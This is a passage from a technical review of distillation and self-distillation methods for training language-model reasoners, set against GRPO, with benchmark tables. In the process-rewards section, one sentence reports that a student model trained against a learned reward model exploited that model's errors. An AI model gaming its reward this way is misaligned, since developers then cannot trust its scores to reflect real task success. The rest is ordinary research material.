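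Overlap that fails to rise during training is also a useful warning sign. In a successful run, the share of likely tokens that the models had in common rose from about 72% to more than 91%, whereas in a failed run it hardly changed. Training only on the shared tokens worked about as well as training on all the student's likely tokens. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that students learn most where the models disagree, because Yu and colleagues were choosing among positions, while Li and colleagues were choosing among candidate tokens at each position. A student can learn most at positions where both models have the same few likely tokens but rank them differently. Overlap can still mislead, because repetitive text also raises it.

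Small changes to the training problems can improve compatibility. When Li and colleagues replaced the instructions around each problem with those from the teacher's own training, accuracy rose on all three benchmarks. Using problems from the teacher's training also helped, but it made the student's writing much less varied, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing in other problems.

Even when the teacher and student are compatible, the length of the student's attempts is limited. The pair of models whose overlap rose above 91% also became unstable in training when attempts could run to 10,000 tokens or more.

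## Making outcome rewards denser and combining them with distillation

A separate teacher may be unavailable, or unreliable once the student has made a mistake, so researchers have also tried to derive token-level signals from the outcome reward. Several methods from 2026, in which the student rereads its own attempt after being given the result, often beat GRPO. But a signal derived only from pass-or-fail verdicts contains no more information about the task than the verdicts.

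### Process rewards

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested process rewards, which score each step of a solution. They had people label about 800,000 steps in model-written maths solutions and trained a reward model on the labels. They used it to choose one of 1,860 attempts at each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Its choices were correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final outcomes. The experiment did not test how well a student model would learn from these scores.

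DeepSeek tried process rewards while developing R1 and in 2025 reported three difficulties. General reasoning is hard to divide into clear steps. Automatic labels for individual steps were unsatisfactory, while human labels were hard to collect at scale. A student trained against a learned reward model tended to exploit the model's errors, so the reward model needed retraining. DeepSeek concluded that process rewards were useful for ranking attempts, but that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the added computation.

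Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* that reliable process reward models are still hard to build. Developers can avoid human labels by having a model finish each partial solution many times and counting the successes, but eight completions after each of 20 steps adds 160 completions per attempt. Other methods infer step rewards from outcomes. Self-distillation is an alternative that needs neither step labels nor extra completions.

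### A student that scores itself in hindsight

A model can often find a mistake more easily once it has seen an error message or a correct solution. The same model can therefore act as the teacher when it has this information and as the student when it does not. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Each training step has four stages:

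1. The student attempts a problem several times, and a checker tests each attempt.
2. For each attempt, the program builds a new prompt from the problem and some feedback, such as an error message or a successful attempt from the same group.
3. The model rereads the original attempt after this new prompt. It writes nothing, but it assigns a new probability to every token.
4. The program compares the new probabilities with the old ones and updates the student.

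With $x$ for the problem and $f$ for the feedback, the advantage of token $a_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, f, a_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

This is the advantage from on-policy distillation, with the informed model as the teacher. In one example, Qwen3-8B had written a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n. When the model was given the feedback "Don't include n", its predictions differed from its original answer at only a few tokens, where the code set the end of the range.

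On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. SDPO does need a fairly stable teacher. When Hübotter and colleagues always used the latest student as the teacher, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start and 49.3% with one slowly updated toward the student.

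In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a reference solution instead. Their method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), uses one student attempt per problem and compares the student's whole next-token distributions with those of a frozen teacher. On four maths benchmarks, it did slightly better than GRPO for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and slightly worse for the 1.7-billion model. It needed 8 to 12 times fewer generated tokens, partly because its attempts stopped at 1,024 tokens while GRPO's could run to 16,384. The student's prompt also lacked the chat format in the teacher's prompt, a mismatch Zhao and colleagues discovered after releasing the paper, so some of the teacher's signal may have been about format.

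*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) introduces SD-Zero, a method that needs only a pass-or-fail verdict on each attempt. Most models are poor at revising an attempt when told only that it failed, so SD-Zero first teaches this skill. The student attempts a problem, receives a sentence telling it either to start over or to rephrase a correct solution, and writes a new version. It then trains on about 6,000 revisions that reached the right answer. In the next phase, a frozen copy of this model reads each new attempt and its verdict, and scores each token in the attempt by how likely it would be in a revised version.

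| Method | What the teacher has | Model and test | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Error messages and successful attempts | Qwen3-8B, programming | 27.9% | 41.2% | 48.8% |
| OPSD | A reference solution | Qwen3-8B, maths | 50.0% | 51.3% | 52.2% |
| SD-Zero | The attempt and its verdict | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, maths and programming | 49.8% | 53.1% | 60.3% |

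Most of SD-Zero's gain came from training on revisions, which alone brought the model to 57.6%. The self-distillation phase, which uses token scores, added 2.7 points and halved the length of the model's answers. Self-distillation without the revision training barely helped. All the methods compared made one pass through the problems and generated similar numbers of responses, and He and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO might benefit from more passes.

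### What a verdict can and cannot provide

SD-Zero computes its token scores from the student's parameters, the student's attempts and the verdicts. By the data processing inequality, the scores cannot add information about the task beyond what these inputs contain. If a student makes eight attempts of 1,000 tokens each, self-distillation turns eight verdicts into 8,000 scores. But eight right-or-wrong verdicts can form only 256 patterns, so the update carries at most 8 bits about which answers are right, the same limit as for GRPO.

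The limit also applies to SDPO when the teacher's context includes a successful attempt from the same group but no error messages, because the student generated that attempt.

A student can learn more from the same few bits if the algorithm assigns credit to the right tokens. Suppose only 10 of an attempt's 1,000 tokens affect the outcome. GRPO gives all 1,000 the same advantage, so the other 990 contribute only noise. If a self-teacher gave an advantage only to the 10 that matter, and each token contributed equal and independent noise, the variance of the update would fall by a factor of 100. The student would need about 1% as many attempts to get an equally clear signal, though each verdict would still provide at most one bit. The information about which tokens are likely to matter comes from the model's earlier training.

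Shen and colleagues give a formula for how self-distillation divides the feedback among tokens. If the model's predictions with and without feedback both follow from one consistent set of probabilities, the token advantages in an attempt $\tau$ add up to

$$\sum_t A_t = \log \frac{P(f \mid x, \tau)}{P(f \mid x)}$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the feedback. Suppose the feedback is "correct", and the model's estimated chance of success is 1/4 before the attempt and 1 after reading all of it. The advantages then total $\log_2(1/0.25) = 2$ bits, whether the attempt has 100 tokens or 10,000. A token that raises the estimate from 1/4 to 1/2 gets 1 bit, and a token that leaves it unchanged gets none. If attempts and verdicts follow the model's probabilities, the average total is the mutual information between attempt and verdict, which is at most 1 bit for a pass-or-fail verdict.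 Training doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions are consistent in this way, so the formula is an idealization.

Error messages do add information. Hübotter and colleagues compared kinds of feedback after 60 steps of training on programming problems. Students reached 42.6% when the teacher's prompt contained the student's successful attempts, 39.9% when it contained the checker's output, and 48.3% when it contained both. Adding the failed attempt as well lowered this to 44.5%, because the teacher became more likely to repeat it. SD-Zero must include the attempt, since a verdict means little without it. This may be one reason its teacher needs separate training in revision.

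Richer feedback can help even without a separate score for each token. One version of SDPO gave every token in an attempt the average of that attempt's token advantages, much as GRPO spreads its reward evenly across tokens. This version still beat GRPO, and using separate advantages for each token improved it further. Part of SDPO's lead over GRPO on programming problems therefore comes from what the feedback contains, and part from more precise credit assignment.

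Informative feedback matters most before the first success, when every attempt gets the same reward. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on one programming problem at a time, choosing problems the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. GRPO would learn nothing until an attempt passed, but SDPO could learn from each error message. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of success.

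Reference solutions can provide even more information, especially for problems the student rarely solves. OPSD therefore has more information than GRPO in their comparison, as well as a denser signal. Supervised fine-tuning used the same solutions, but the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 50.0% with it and 52.2% with OPSD, so how the student uses the information also matters.

Giving the self-teacher more information did not always produce a better student. He and colleagues also tested a self-teacher that was given solutions by DeepSeek-R1, but their Qwen model reached only 51.2% with it, well below its score with SD-Zero. A self-teacher must be able to use its feedback to score tokens well, which may explain why OPSD fell behind GRPO at 1.7 billion parameters and why SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

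### Credit for generic tokens

Self-distillation assigns some credit to tokens that have little to do with the problem. Shen and colleagues examined a solution to a programming problem about binary strings. The self-teacher gave "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" about as much credit as the choice of algorithm.

A method called CREDIT separates the two kinds of credit by replacing the problem in the teacher's prompt with an unrelated one, while keeping the attempt and the feedback. If the teacher still gives a token a high probability, its preference for that token is generic. CREDIT subtracts a tenth of the token's log-probability under the unrelated problem from the token's advantage. This takes one more forward pass over the attempt and made each training step about 1% longer.

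| Average over science questions and tool use | GRPO | SDPO | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 54.6% | 63.8% | 68.2% |

More than half of the OLMo improvement over SDPO came from biology, where the score rose from 42.0% to 54.1%. Each of those figures has a margin of error of more than 11 points. On programming problems, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 48.1% to 49.8%. The gains are consistent with a generic component that does some harm, but they don't show how large it is.

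Subtracting more of the generic part made the results worse. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a weaker training signal. Another possibility is that some generic credit is useful, since a habit such as checking arithmetic helps with many problems and would look generic in this test. In on-policy distillation, much of the early improvement seems to come from a direction that different problems share.

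### When a better teacher lowers the reward

Moving a student closer to a teacher can make the student worse, even when feedback makes the teacher better than the student. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, proved this for reverse KL with an example in which the student chooses among three actions. The table gives illustrative numbers for such a case. Each update is a small natural-gradient step, with its size measured by the change in the student's probabilities rather than its parameters.

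| | Excellent action (reward 1) | Mediocre action (0.5) | Bad action (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5% | 75% | 20% | 0.425 |
| Teacher | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.500 |
| Student after a reverse KL step | 7% | 69% | 24% | 0.415 |
| Student after a forward KL step | 8.5% | 69.5% | 22% | 0.433 |

The student chooses the mediocre action far more often than the teacher does, so reverse KL sharply lowers that action's probability. Most of the lost probability goes to the bad action, which the student already chose four times as often as the excellent one. Forward KL moves every probability the same fraction of the way toward the teacher's, so the average reward also moves toward the teacher's.

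If the teacher stayed fixed and the student could copy it exactly, a student trained with reverse KL would eventually reach the teacher's reward of 0.5 too. The temporary loss of reward matters more in self-distillation, where the teacher may change along with the student.

Agrawal and colleagues' method, DistIL, adapts DAgger by training the student on the teacher's whole distribution in the states the student reaches. It uses the soft-label loss, which has the same gradient as forward KL at a given prefix. It also penalizes earlier tokens for disagreement later in the attempt, much as *MiniLLM* did with its discount factor. SDPO and OPSD omit this penalty, and Agrawal and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which omitting it limits the average reward to 1/3 instead of 2/5.

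A small enough DistIL step provably improves the student whenever the teacher has a higher average reward, assuming that the distribution of prefixes is fixed and that the student's parameters can represent a small move toward the teacher. A second theorem bounds the student's remaining gap to the teacher after $n$ rounds. The bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ in general and as $n^{-1/2}$ for a nearly deterministic teacher. Both rates depend on how well the student's behaviour covers the teacher's, and coverage can be very poor when every prefix counts as a separate state.

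DistIL averaged 76.1% on four science subjects with Qwen3-8B, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for the better of two GRPO versions. On programming problems it reached 48.2%, compared with 46.7% and 40.5%. DistIL differs from SDPO in both the direction of KL and the treatment of later disagreement, so these comparisons don't show which change helped. Penalising tokens for later disagreement also risks encouraging repetitive loops, because it favours prefixes with predictable continuations.

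Reference solutions can help a model learn from problems it has never solved. Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 738 maths problems that it had failed in all 512 attempts. GRPO left the model unchanged because every advantage was zero, and fine-tuning on the reference solutions lowered most test scores. DistIL, which put the same solutions in the teacher's prompt, improved the model and beat the next-best method by 3.8 points on AIME 2025.

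### Spending scarce problems on the teacher

Developers often have only a small number of problems with reliable answers, which they can use to train either the student or its teacher. Sang, Xu and colleagues compared the two choices in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (May 2026), using a student of 1.7 billion parameters and about 17,000 maths problems. They either trained the student directly with GRPO, or trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher with GRPO and then distilled it into the student. In the distillation, the student first learned from the teacher's text with forward KL, then went through on-policy distillation.

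| How the student learned | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the student | 75.9% | 19.8% |
| GRPO on the student, with about 4 times the compute | 76.1% | 20.1% |
| Transfer from the original 8B teacher | 71.5% | 15.0% |
| Transfer from the 8B teacher after GRPO | 79.3% | 25.2% |
| Transfer from a 1.7B teacher after GRPO | 76.5% | 20.6% |

Training the teacher first gave the best student. It took about four times the compute of ordinary GRPO on the student, but giving the student that much extra GRPO training barely helped.

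The other rows suggest that dense scores alone did not produce the gain. The original 8-billion-parameter teacher also scored every token, yet its student did worse than one trained with GRPO. A GRPO-trained teacher the same size as the student added only 0.6 points on MATH, which is within the margin of error. The large improvement required a teacher both stronger than the student and trained on the task.

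The pass-rate curve is one explanation for the larger model's advantage. Suppose the student solves a problem 1% of the time and the teacher solves it 30% of the time. A reward provides 0.08 bits on average for the student's attempt and 0.88 bits for the teacher's, so the teacher gets about 11 times as much information per attempt from the same labelled problem. The teacher can then pass on what it learned to the student through as many tokens as the developer can generate, without using more labelled problems.

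Both parts of the transfer helped. Omitting the forward KL stage lowered the MATH score from 79.3% to 77.6%, and omitting on-policy distillation lowered it to 76.0%. Outcome rewards still helped the student after the transfer. When Sang and colleagues used half the problems for the teacher and the transfer, the student reached 75.4%. GRPO on the other half then raised its score to 78.5%, while the same amount of GRPO on the problems already used raised it only to 75.7%.

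The ranking held in another model family and on another task. A Llama student with 8 billion parameters scored 59.8% on MATH after GRPO, 55.4% after transfer from the original 70-billion-parameter teacher, and 62.1% after transfer from the same teacher once it had been trained with GRPO. On HumanEval, a programming test, the corresponding scores for a Qwen2.5 student were 87.9%, 87.5% and 91.2%. The reported errors reflect variation among test problems, not among training runs.

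These results agree with Liu and colleagues' finding that GRPO often beats distillation from a larger off-the-shelf teacher. They are more favourable to large teachers that have trained on the task than Liu and colleagues' results, which were best with a teacher of the student's own size. Sang and colleagues' forward KL stage may have made their larger teachers easier to learn from.

### Adding a reward to distillation

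A developer can also use both signals in the same update by adding their advantages. GRPO's advantages are noisy but point toward higher reward on average, whereas a self-teacher's are less noisy but may point in a slightly wrong direction. Hübotter and colleagues tried a mixture with 90% of the weight on GRPO. The mixture clearly beat SDPO for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, whose self-teacher was unreliable, but did slightly worse than SDPO for stronger models.

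Results with a separate teacher were also mixed. In *Muted Distillation*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a 397-billion-parameter teacher to train a 4-billion-parameter student as an agent that works over many turns. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher tended to prolong the student's unfinished reasoning, and the student learned to do the same. So they hid the student's private reasoning from the teacher and trained only on the text and commands that followed it. On OfficeQA Pro, which asks questions about US Treasury bulletins, this cut the student's output from 36,000 tokens per episode to 15,600 and raised accuracy from 35.0% to 37.7%.

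They then added an outcome reward, using a variant of GRPO. SpreadsheetBench tests whether an agent can write programs that edit spreadsheets. The last two columns show results on harder versions of both tests, which the researchers had not used in training.

| Training signal | SpreadsheetBench | OfficeQA Pro | SpreadsheetBench 2 | OfficeQA Pro v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 57.7% | 42.4% | 16.6% | 15.6% |
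| Muted distillation | 60.3% | 37.7% | 37.6% | 15.1% |
| Both | 64.6% | 40.6% | 38.5% | 9.6% |

Combining the outcome reward with distillation worked best on both spreadsheet tests. The student wrote 35,300 tokens per SpreadsheetBench episode with the reward alone, and adding distillation cut this to 9,900. On OfficeQA Pro, where the reward alone already produced short and accurate episodes, adding distillation lowered the score slightly. On the harder version, the combination did worse than either signal alone.

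Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two signals pulled the same tokens in different directions. The teacher may also have had less to teach on OfficeQA Pro, where it scored 50.9%, only 8.5 points above the student trained on rewards, compared with a lead of 19.6 points on SpreadsheetBench. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the differences on OfficeQA Pro. The runs with a reward also generated eight times as many episodes per step as distillation alone, which may account for part of the gain from adding the reward on SpreadsheetBench.
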